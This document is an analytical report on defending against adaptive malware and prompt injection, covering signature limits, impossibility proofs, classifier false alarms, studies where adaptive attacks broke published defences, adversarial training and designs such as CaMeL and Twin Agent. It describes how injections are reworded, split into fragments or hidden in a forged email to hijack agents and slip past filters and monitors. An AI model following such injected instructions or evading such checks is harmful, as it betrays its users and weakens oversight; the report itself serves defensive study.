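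Signature-based detection works well for attacks that don't change. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Feng and Sakurai, 2025) credits signature-based tools with high accuracy and few false alarms on known threats. Snort, an open-source program from 1998 that checks network traffic against a list of rules, is still part of Cisco's commercial firewalls.

The survey also lists drawbacks of signature-based detection. Encryption can hide the pattern a signature is meant to match. Someone has to keep the rules up to date, and checking fast traffic against many rules takes a lot of computing power. Because each rule matches an isolated pattern, these tools also have trouble recognising an attack that unfolds in stages, each of which looks harmless alone.

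In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, the computer scientist Fred Cohen (1984; not the Cohen who built Morris II) illustrated the basic weakness of signature-based detection with an imaginary virus that writes the number 1234567 on the first line of every program it infects. A scanner that refuses to run programs with that line stops every copy, but it fails as soon as someone changes the number. Cohen concluded that although defenders can always design a check for a particular virus, attackers can always design another virus that evades it.

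### Viruses that changed their appearance

The Cascade virus encrypted itself, so its copies looked different, but each copy needed a short routine to decrypt the rest. That routine never changed, so scanners could look for it. In 1990, the Chameleon family of viruses began to vary the decryption routine too, and a fixed signature no longer worked.

A tool called the Dark Avenger Mutation Engine then let other virus writers disguise their code in the same way. *Hunting for Metamorphic* describes tests in which Vesselin Bontchev found that most scanners missed some of the infected files, occasionally as many as 10%. If the user replaces only the infected files that the scanner finds, the missed ones accumulate as the virus spreads, until every file on the computer could be infected without the scanner reporting anything.

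In *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, Nachenberg (1997) wrote that traditional scanning couldn't detect the most complex of these viruses at a reasonable cost, but that antivirus companies had found a solution called generic decryption. The scanner runs a suspicious program inside a simulated computer, waits for it to decrypt itself, and then searches the decrypted code for a signature. This works when the decrypted virus is the same in every copy.

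*Generic Detection of Code Injection Attacks* describes a detector, Nemu, that does not use signatures for particular attacks. Nemu runs suspicious network data in a simulated processor and looks for behaviour typical of injected code. It can detect previously unseen code, but only if the code behaves in one of the ways Nemu's developers have described.

A language model can remove the fixed code that generic decryption uncovers. If it writes a new program for the same task each time, as in the Ransomware 3.0 experiments, the programs may have no common code to find. PROMPTFLUX's planned hourly rewrites would have had a similar effect.

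Ordinary prose is even easier to vary than code. If an injected instruction has 20 places where the writer can choose among three equivalent wordings, it has 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible versions, which is too many to list. A defender who knew every wording could match them all with one rule that accepts any of the three in each place. But if each place had a fourth wording that the defender didn't know, there would be about 1.1 trillion versions, and the rule would match only 0.3% of them. Some versions would work less well than others, as the experiments with text worms showed, but an attacker may need only one version that works.

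### Why no program can detect every virus

Better rules can't close this gap completely. Cohen proved that no detector can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is a virus, meaning a program that infects others. If a perfect detector existed, a virus writer could build a program that runs the detector on itself, then infects nothing if the result is "virus" and infects other programs if the result is "not a virus". The detector would be wrong in both cases, so it couldn't be perfect.

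David Evans reaches the same conclusion from the halting problem in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Evans's argument starts with an arbitrary program, prevents it from changing real files, and adds an infection routine at the end. The combined program infects something only if the original program stops, so a perfect virus detector would also solve the halting problem.

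Cohen used a similar contradiction to show that no program can always tell whether two versions of an evolving virus are equivalent. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list other malware analysis tasks that no program can perform without error, including matching samples to a set of templates and detecting behaviour that begins only after a trigger.

These proofs rule out only a detector that always finishes and is right about every possible program, so one that is right about nearly all the programs people encounter may still be possible. A detector can also avoid every false alarm by flagging nothing, or every miss by flagging everything. Evans notes that antivirus companies choose a compromise between the two.

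The proofs also assume a computer with unlimited memory. On a real computer, a detector could in theory simulate a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, but this would take far too long. A computer with 16 kilobytes of memory can be in 2^131,072 different states, a number with more than 39,000 digits. (Evans gives 81 digits, which is much too low, but his conclusion holds.)

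Cohen and Evans disagree about whether watching a program's behaviour avoids the problem. Evans sees no theoretical reason a behavioural detector couldn't be perfect, if someone could define malicious behaviour precisely enough. Cohen argues that the same behaviour can be legitimate or harmful, depending on its purpose. For example, a compiler, which turns source code into a working program, may produce a new version of itself, which counts as an infection under Cohen's definition.

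*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows how both can be right. It proves that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specific actions if it sees every action and can stop it in time. No monitor can do the same for every rule about what a piece of text would cause once someone runs or follows it. A monitor could therefore block every attempt to delete a file, but it couldn't reliably block only the malicious ones.

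Song, Locasto and colleagues (2009), in *On the infeasibility of modeling polymorphic shellcode*, measured how well existing tools disguised shellcode, the short piece of machine code that an exploit injects into a running program. They concluded that modelling disguised shellcode with signatures, or with certain kinds of statistics, is probably intractable. They expected signatures to work in the short term but not to generalise to future attacks.

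This judgement rests on experiments rather than a proof, so the word "infeasibility" in the title is a little strong. But it is more directly relevant than Cohen's proof to what a company should buy. Song and colleagues suggested describing normal traffic and flagging whatever doesn't fit, so defenders wouldn't have to predict every new disguise. They also warned that such a detector must keep false alarms very low, and that attackers will exploit this requirement.

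### Can a filter judge what text means?

A model can follow instructions in text much as a computer runs a program, so similar limits can apply to detecting prompt injections. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) compares filters that look for forbidden strings with filters that judge meaning. If a text describes a program, judging its meaning requires working out what the program would do. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to nearly every question about a program's behaviour, so no filter can do this without error in every case. This applies to a model's inputs as well as its outputs.

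The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real inputs and outputs, because they have a maximum length. Glukhov and colleagues therefore made a separate argument about outputs of limited length. A capable model can encode its answer on request, so a filter that doesn't know which codes the user can read can't be sure that a harmless-looking answer isn't an encoded forbidden one. This argument doesn't cover inputs, and it assumes that the model applies the code accurately, which real models don't always do. The researchers concluded that developers should treat filtering as a security problem and also use measures such as access controls and user monitoring to reduce the risk.

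A filter can also fail because it has less computing power than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved this using time-lock puzzles, which are encrypted messages that take a set amount of computation to open. They constructed a model that can open such a message and follow the harmful instruction inside. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, these prompts are indistinguishable from harmless ones to any filter that runs much faster than the model.

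Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they constructed may behave in a contrived way. They have shown that a filter that uses little compute can't protect every possible model, but they haven't shown that such a filter would fail for any model in use. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves another limit, but only for defences that alter prompts smoothly and leave safe ones unchanged. That limit doesn't apply to blocklists or to systems that can reject a prompt.

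None of these proofs establishes how often a filter will be wrong. Amer and colleagues show that a filter can enforce a list of banned phrasings perfectly. If the rule instead concerns a text's effects, and the model can produce text of any length, every filter will misjudge infinitely many texts. But those texts may be ones almost nobody writes, so the average error could still be tiny.

A filter's low average error is less reassuring when an attacker chooses the text. Suppose one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, half of the attacks get past the filter, and each success costs at least $10,000. The expected loss is at least 0.001 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $5 per use, however accurate the filter is on other text.

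### Classifiers and false alarms

Instead of a list of patterns, developers can use a classifier, a model that learns from examples of attacks and harmless text and then scores new text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a classifier with 86 million parameters, far fewer than most of the models it protects. *RAISED* (2026) describes a setup in which software runs Prompt Guard 2 on every new tool response before the agent reads it. If the classifier flags a response, the software replaces all of it with a short notice.

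A classifier can recognise a reworded injection because texts with similar meanings tend to produce similar patterns of activity inside it. It might catch many of the 3.5 billion versions in the earlier example without having seen any of them. But it learns from known attacks, so it may miss a new kind. It may also flag a harmless article about prompt injection because the article uses similar language.

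The text alone may also not show whether a request is an attack. A request to forward a document to the accountant is normal from the user's manager but may be an attack from a stranger. Attackers succeed even more often when they adapt to a classifier. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the detectors.

Even an accurate classifier can be hard to use, because hostile documents are usually rare. Suppose one document in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 99% of hostile documents and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. In a million documents, 100 are hostile, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless documents, so only about 1% of its 10,098 alerts are correct.

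Catching all 100 hostile documents would hardly change that percentage. Reducing false alarms helps much more, as the table shows with the detector still catching 99% of attacks.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in a million documents | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 91% |

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) likewise concludes that injection detectors need an extremely low false-alarm rate, which many existing ones do not achieve.

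False alarms cause problems whether a person reviews them or the software acts on them. Someone who has found nothing wrong in the last 99 alerts may not look closely at the next. If the software removes flagged documents automatically, an agent that reads 50 harmless documents has about a 40% chance of losing at least one, assuming a 1% false-alarm rate and independent errors.

A second check can help if it makes different mistakes. If it were as accurate as the first, it would keep 98 of the 99 correct alerts and only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so about half of the remaining alerts would be correct. The original detector alone would do equally well if one document in 100 were hostile. The detector is therefore more useful for messages from unknown senders, which are more likely to be hostile, than for a company's own files.

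### Rewritten malware and divided instructions

*LLMalMorph* (2025) measured how well antivirus programs recognise malware after a language model has rewritten it. The researchers produced 618 variants of ten Windows malware samples, and 449 of the variants (73%) had a lower detection rate than the original. On VirusTotal, where scanners rely mainly on signatures and other checks of the file itself, detection rates fell by an average of 31% for one simple sample and 10–15% for three more complex ones.

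Many antivirus programs can still detect a variant that has a lower detection rate. If 60 programs recognised the original, a 15% reduction would leave about 50 that recognised the variant. Some variants also lost the original's function. In four samples, over 66% of the variants that evaded detection kept it, so up to a third may not have. An expert had to repair code by hand when a variant wouldn't compile.

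The rewritten variants also evaded a machine-learning detector, although the researchers hadn't designed them to fool it. The highest success rate for any sample was 91%. Typical rates were lower, but the result suggests that replacing signatures with machine learning doesn't solve the problem by itself.

Attackers can also split an injected instruction into fragments. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) reported that agents can reconstruct and follow a malicious instruction from incomplete pieces in a long text. Across seven models working with email, GitHub and Slack, the attack succeeded 61.4% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% and 30.0% for two other adaptive attacks that stated the instruction in full. The split version beat the stronger of the two on all seven models, and it could also succeed when the fragments arrived in separate tool outputs.

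These results apply to an attacker who can run the target agent repeatedly while preparing the attack. They measure how often agents followed the instruction, not how often a filter would miss the fragments. But a classifier that checks each tool response separately, as in *RAISED*, might never receive the whole instruction. A filter could instead check everything the agent has read, but it would have to be capable enough to combine the fragments as the agent does, which would make it slower and more expensive.

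### What detection can still catch

An adaptive payload can vary its code or wording, but other parts of the attack are harder to change, such as the access keys and prompts that malware needs to query a commercial model. SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* explains how Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, who found MalTerminal, searched for both.

API keys make good signatures because many providers give them a recognisable form. OpenAI's, for example, contain an encoded version of the company's name. The researchers searched a year of files on VirusTotal and found more than 7,000 that contained keys. Almost all were harmless, and some developers may have left a key in their software by mistake. An embedded key therefore justifies examining a file, but not blocking it.

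To narrow the search, the researchers started with the files that contained the most keys, because known malware often carried spares. The LAMEHUG samples, for instance, contained 284 different Hugging Face keys. This method worked but was slow.

Searching for prompts worked especially well when the researchers extracted the prompts from files, had a language model score how malicious each one looked, and read the highest-scoring ones. They found many hacking tools this way, and the prompts often revealed what a program was for. Neither search would detect an attack that uses the victim's own assistant, since the attacker doesn't need to supply a program or a key.

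Defenders can also look for calls to a model service, though SentinelLABS warns that these can be hard to distinguish from legitimate use of the same service. Knowing which machine made the call helps, because a request from an office printer is more suspicious than one from a programmer's laptop.

Old signatures can still catch malware that uses new techniques. The security company Akamai describes malware that hid its communications among requests to a model service. VirusTotal already listed the file as malicious, and it matched several existing signatures.

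Defenders can also look for behaviour that the attack requires, such as the mass file changes that company-wide ransomware makes. Cohen suggested in 1984 that defenders choose events that are rare in normal use and raise an alert when those events become too frequent.

A monitor can perfectly enforce a limit of, say, 100 changed files an hour, because it only has to count. But the count doesn't show why the files changed. A programmer may legitimately rename several hundred at once, while an attack that touches only a few, as the Ransomware 3.0 prototype did, may stay below the limit. Choosing the limit therefore involves the same tradeoff between false alarms and missed attacks.

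Cohen recognised that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay within it, but noted that the threshold could still slow the virus down. At 100 files an hour, ransomware would need 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks, to encrypt 200,000 files, which would give defenders much longer to find it by other means.

Detection can still catch some attacks on agents by checking their tool calls. An attacker can word an injected email in billions of ways, but to send a confidential file to a stranger, the agent has to make a call that specifies the file and the recipient. The software that carries out the call can check both without interpreting the email. This check won't catch an attack that puts harmful content into an otherwise normal action, such as a false figure in a report the user asked the agent to send.

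## Which defences hold when the attacker adapts to them?

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (released in October 2025 and presented at USENIX Security 2026), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

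An earlier, smaller study had similar results. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (April 2025) bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates consistently over 50%.

### Twelve defences in four families

Prompting defences add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. An automated search broke each defence in at least 95% of scenarios on three of four models. Repeating the request helps little when the attacker presents the injected demand as a step towards fulfilling that request. A third defence, RPO, adds a safety prompt that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning defeated RPO on 98% of harmful requests.

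Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign defend a model by training it on attacks prepared in advance. Adaptive attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign from 2% to 96%.

The third family of defences consists of filters. The researchers tested four detectors with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The search succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios against three of them, and in 71% against PIGuard, which did best.

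The last family of defences relies on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under inspection, and treats the text as hostile if the model doesn't repeat the word. Attackers got past it in every case. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the injected text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker didn't know about the second run and in 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked.

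The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo's simulated agent tasks. The search could query the defended agent up to 800 times per scenario.

| Defence | Broken by a fixed attack | Broken by the search | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
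| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard slowed the search most, but it also stopped the agent from completing almost half the tasks it could otherwise do.

### Why fixed tests misled, and how much the attackers had in their favour

The results for GPT-5 Mini show how a fixed test can mislead. AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on the undefended model, so even a useless defence would have earned a perfect score. The search succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

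Developers also tend to design a defence around known attacks and then test it on similar ones. This measures how well the defence handles the attacks it was built for, but a real attacker can look for different ones. When developers used automated attacks, they usually ran a general-purpose method with a small budget and didn't adapt it to the defence.

*The Attacker Moves Second* goes slightly too far in concluding that prompting defences add nothing. The search broke GPT-5 Mini in 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 75% without it. Results vary a lot from run to run, so a repeat might narrow the gap. The researchers expect that a larger budget would break this model too.

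The test conditions favoured the attackers, who saw how the agent responded to each attempt and, against the filters, also received the detector's confidence score. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual succeeded in 75%, so part of the human advantage came from having many people try.

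The researchers justify these conditions with a principle from cryptography, that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works and has plenty of computing power. Their figures therefore measure whether someone can break a defence, not how often an ordinary attacker would. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), a realistic attacker plants one injection that has to work on agents handling many different user requests, and may find out only about the attempts that succeed. However, the typical successful search against Gemini needed only 13 to 46 queries, and anyone who can buy the same assistant can make that many attempts in private.

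These studies use "adaptive" in two senses, which He and colleagues, who built PIPETTE, name separately. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works. An iterative-adaptive attacker revises its text after each attempt but may know nothing about the defence. A defence that survives only iterative-adaptive attackers could still have a weakness that someone who had read its documentation would find.

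### Adversarial training and GPT-5.6

Adversarial training puts attacks into a model's training tasks and rewards the model for ignoring them while finishing the user's work. It aims to make the model follow the instruction hierarchy even when an attacker tries to subvert it. Training on a fixed set of attacks can fail when the attacker adapts, as it did for Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign. *The Attacker Moves Second* cites earlier research on image recognition, where adversarial training gave meaningful robustness only if it kept generating new attacks against the model as the model improved.

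OpenAI generated attacks with GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and mixed them into GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of a pool of these attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back some datasets and one whole type of work, agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks in these held-out sets.

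GPT-5.6 did better in scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. None of the human-written attacks in the Arena dataset worked, although the grading software wrongly counted one as a success. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for such scenarios and could practise on GPT-5.6, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9% of direct injections that imitated its reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

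The 4% figure is the most relevant here because the attacker could revise its work and OpenAI had turned off the other safeguards a product would have. It is an average over attempts, though, so a persistent attacker would break more than 4% of scenarios. GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. It could practise on GPT-5.6 during the test, but an attacker trained specifically against GPT-5.6 might do better. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

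### Training the model's internal activity

Activation Consistency Training, or ACT, teaches a model to start its answer as though the attack weren't there. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, prepared pairs of prompts, one clean and one containing an attack. Both prompts end with the same few formatting tokens, typically about six, just before the model begins to respond. Training minimises the difference in internal activity at those tokens:

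loss = Σ<sub>ℓ,t</sub> ‖*h*(attacked prompt)<sub>ℓ,t</sub> − *h*<sub>0</sub>(clean prompt)<sub>ℓ,t</sub>‖²

Here *h* is the activity of the model being trained at layer ℓ and token *t*, and *h*<sub>0</sub> is the original model's. The sum is zero if the attack has no effect on the model's state when it starts to reason. For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is the harmful request in plain words, which the original model would usually refuse.

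To test the method, the team trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar test cases in which at least one attempt worked. Each case allowed eight attempts for injections and 40 for jailbreaks.

| Model | Injections, no defence | Injections, ACT | Jailbreaks, no defence | Jailbreaks, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 63% | 100% | 14% |
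| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 59% | 100% | 0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 91% | 50% | 97% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 37% | 94% | 1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | 96–100% | 88% | 33% |

ACT defended well against jailbreaks on three of the models but poorly against injections on all five. Gemma's result is a range because the paper gives two conflicting figures. On the same benchmark, fixed injections succeeded against the defended Gemma 2% of the time. Eight independent attempts at that rate would succeed in about 15% of cases, so most of the increase came from adaptation rather than extra attempts.

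The difference between jailbreaks and injections may arise because a model facing a jailbreak only has to recognise a request it should refuse, while a model facing an injection has to keep using the document that contains it. Shah and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

In an experiment directly relevant to attacks through a model's reasoning, researchers replaced the defended model's chain of thought with one in which the undefended model had decided to comply with a jailbreak. Models trained with ACT still refused at least 98% of the time, whereas most of the models trained on example outputs followed the planted reasoning. Models trained with ACT seem to settle on refusing before the reasoning starts, which would make ACT a promising defence against imitated thoughts. But the researchers planted the thoughts directly, and the injection tests used single questions with no tools,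 so how ACT would perform in an agent is unknown.

Jailbreak training also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 3 to 8 percentage points.

### Attackers and defenders that learn together

In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent, Qwen3.5-9B, together with an attacker that could inject text several times during one task and see the agent's responses. Each trained against current and earlier versions of the other, so that both could still counter older tactics. In the final stage, the trained attackers targeted stronger models, and the agent learned from recordings of those models finishing the task safely.

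Across 1,187 test cases, the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 41.3% to 0.22%. The share of tasks that the agent completed without being compromised rose from 39.6% to 76.2%. Practice against the attacker had reduced attack success only to 25.8%, so the recordings accounted for most of the reduction.

The benefit of the recordings varied on other researchers' benchmarks. On InjecAgent, which uses fixed attacks, the final stage cut the success rate of the stronger set of attacks from 17.4% to 2.0%. On AgentLAB, where GPT-5.4 wrote adaptive attacks, the joint practice cut the success rate from 37.4% to 15.8%, and the final stage lowered it only slightly further, to 14.1%. The agent may have learned to resist the style of the adaptive attackers it trained with, although the tasks also differed. CoER's attackers started from the same base model as the agent, and its developers acknowledge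 that other kinds of attacker might find weaknesses that these attackers missed.

The attacker in the main test was also fairly weak against strong models. It succeeded in only 0.84% of cases against GPT-5.4, which had received none of this training. When the researchers gave four of their attackers two attempts each, the share of cases where CoER's agent failed at least once rose to 5%. That is still low for a nine-billion-parameter model, but the 14.1% figure is a better guide to what an unfamiliar adaptive attacker might achieve.

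### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Defence by design assumes that an attacker will sometimes control the model, and limits the damage in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* left out several designs of this kind. They plan the task before reading any untrusted text, so in most of the study's scenarios the injection could not have worked. The results are therefore not evidence against these designs, although according to the paper they suit only a limited set of tasks.

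The simplest measure is least privilege, or giving an agent only the access its job requires. An agent that sorts email may not need to delete files or open the payroll system. But permissions for whole tools are often too coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent allowed to send email can leak a secret in a message that looks ordinary. To prevent that, the software has to control what information goes into each action as well as which actions are available.

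CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines several controls. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tags every value with its source and who may read it, and checks the tags before each tool call.

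### One hostile email, step by step

Suppose a user asks her assistant to send the draft budget to the address in this morning's email from her accountant. The email is a forgery that gives an outsider's address and contains a hidden instruction to forward the company's contracts.

The privileged model receives only the user's request. It writes a program with four steps: find the email, extract the address, find the budget, and send the budget to that address. None of the steps involves the contracts.

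The software runs the program, fetches the email and tags its contents as coming from outside. It then uses the quarantined model to find the address in them. The hidden instruction may hijack that model completely, but the model can't open a file or send a message. Its output goes into a tagged variable that the privileged model never reads, so the instruction can't change the plan and the attempt to steal the contracts fails.

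The outsider's address gets further because the plan calls for an address. Before sending the message, the software checks whether the recipient is allowed to read the budget. The outsider isn't, so the software blocks the message or asks the user what to do. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses an altered recipient as an example of what CaMeL stops.

Neither result depends on how the attacker worded the email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalises this idea by proving that, in programs written in its formal language, changing data marked as untrusted cannot change any value the system accepts as trusted. The proof depends on the data being marked correctly and on policies that check the marks.

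User confirmation is useful in cases that a rule can't settle. The software should show the actual recipient and file from the tool call, because a hijacked agent could describe a harmful action as routine. It should also ask rarely, because people stop reading frequent requests carefully.

### What these designs don't prevent

If the forged email had named a colleague who was allowed to see the budget, the message would have gone through. If the user had asked for a summary of the email, the quarantined model could have written a false one. Neither attack requires an unauthorised action, so the tags provide little protection against them.

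An attacker can also influence which part of an approved plan the agent follows. For example, a plan might tell the agent to buy a product if a page lists it as in stock, and to choose a substitute otherwise. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls manipulating such choices "branch steering". The problem is harder to control in agents that operate a screen, because the same click might pay a bill or close a window, so a rule that restricts payments has no fixed action to apply to.

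*SoK* (2026) lists further limits of CaMeL. The system relies on the user's request being trustworthy and the policies being correct. Information may also leak through side channels, such as how long an operation takes, or through a series of transfers that the policies allow individually.

### What they cost

The main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% without a defence. They gave CaMeL three attempts to produce a working plan instead of the usual ten. That explains only a little of the loss, since CaMeL's developers had reported about 35%. The results for this model don't match the description in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, which calls CaMeL's task performance comparable to that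 of an undefended agent.

Planning first works badly when the agent has to learn what to do as it goes. A programmer fixing a bug, for example, reads the report, tries a fix and revises it after seeing the error. When Hu and colleagues completely separated the agent that could edit code from the one that read the bug reports, the editing agent fixed none of the bugs.

Their alternative, Twin Agent, lets a little information through. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted material and sends short hints to a Safe Agent, which does the work without seeing that material. On the software tasks, each hint could have at most 100 characters, and a detector checked it for injections. The design relies on the observation that attacks on recent models tend to be long, so an attacker would struggle to fit one into a hint.

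The Safe Agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, about the same as an undefended agent, at roughly twice the cost per task. Non-adaptive attacks succeeded 97% of the time without a defence and never succeeded against Twin Agent. On AgentDojo overall, Twin Agent was as useful as the undefended agent and reduced attack success from 41.5% to 0.1%, although it completed fewer of the Slack tasks.

Hu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that used knowledge of the design. They optimised malicious hints against the Safe Agent, then planted instructions that made the Explore Agent pass them on. In a separate test, the Explore Agent complied every time. In the full system, the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of 232 tasks, or 4.7%. None of those 11 attacks succeeded again when each was repeated five times, so their initial success was partly due to chance. However, an attacker can keep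 filing bug reports, and if each had an independent 4.7% chance of success, 15 reports would give about an even chance that at least one succeeds. Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee, and these results support it as a compromise between safety and usefulness rather than as complete protection.

Other designs try to recover some of the usefulness while keeping strict control of data. When a rule blocks an action, *APPA* (2026) looks for a permitted way to continue instead of abandoning the task. No attacks succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, in which agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks. The true success rate for attacks like those tested is therefore probably below about 0.23%, but a new kind of attack could succeed more often.

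### Systems with several agents

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested injections against groups of agents and found an average success rate of 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL instance. Every remaining success occurred because data derived from an untrusted source lost its tags when one agent passed it to another. No attack succeeded when the tags stayed attached to the data.

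Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested a broader mixture of defences on six agents that analysed financial documents. They wrote 50 attacks for each of 14 routes into the system, such as a poisoned document or a message from a compromised agent. Four measures together reduced the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%:

| Measure | What it does | Main result on its own |
|---|---|---|
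| Message signing | Records who sent each message and where its contents came from | Attacks between agents fell from 31% to 2.8% |
| Checks at each agent's boundary | Examine the format, length and wording of messages | Attacks through tool output fell from 43% to 9.5% |
| Least privilege | Gives each agent only the tools for its role | No agent gained access to a tool outside its role |
| Monitoring of communication | Looks for unusual patterns of messages | Attacks through the coordinating agent fell from 28% to 4.5% |

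The attacker did not adapt to these measures. Paul and Nandy had revised attacks that failed against the original system, which protected its agents only with written instructions. They then tested the new defences with the same fixed set of attacks, and they acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might succeed more often. They also used models from 2024, so the starting rate of 31.2% may not describe a current system.

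Paul and Nandy's final success rate of 4.2% is also inconsistent with their other figures. Their rates for the four categories of attack average 3.2% when weighted by the number of routes, and the same calculation reproduces their starting rate exactly. The discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion. It matters much more that the attacks weren't adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew about the boundary checks could search for wording that passes them, as attackers did with the filters in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Signing alone wouldn't stop a hijacked agent either, because the agent could put a valid signature on a harmful message.

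The restriction on tools should hold up better, because an attacker's wording can't give an agent an access token it doesn't have. The defences added 225 milliseconds to a job that took 4.8 seconds, an increase of 4.7%. False alarms could be a greater inconvenience than this delay. The classifier at each boundary wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless material. If that rate applied independently to each of the 15 messages in a typical job, about 30% of jobs would have at least one false alarm.

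### Train the model, or assume that it will fail?

Robust training applies wherever the model is used, so nobody has to write a policy for each tool, and the agent can still change its plan after reading a document. Training can also protect against harms that involve no forbidden action, such as a false summary or an unfair product review. The results for GPT-5.6 are good evidence that training can make successful attacks much rarer, even when the attacker practises on the model.

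The case against relying on training is that its success is always a rate measured against particular attackers. MetaSecAlign seemed nearly invulnerable until it faced stronger attacks, and ACT failed against most adaptive injections on three of its five models. Even if attacks really do succeed only 4% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. A rule that limits payments to known suppliers holds however many times an attacker tries, provided the software enforces it and the attacker can't change the list of suppliers.

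Those who favour training can reply that many useful tasks don't fit rules written in advance. People may turn off a defence that halves an agent's usefulness, or grant the agent broad permissions so that work can continue. Someone also has to maintain the policies, and a mistaken one may fail without anyone noticing. CaMeL's perfect score on AgentDojo has limited value for a company whose work requires the flexibility that CaMeL removes.

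Training the model lowers the chance that an attacker takes control, while system design limits the damage if one does. Strict limits make most sense for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and sending confidential files, because one successful attack may be enough to cause serious harm. Developers have to rely more on training when the agent's job is to provide judgement. A company whose agent processes invoices could rely on a robust model to read them, while separate software keeps the list of approved bank accounts and requires a person's approval to add one.
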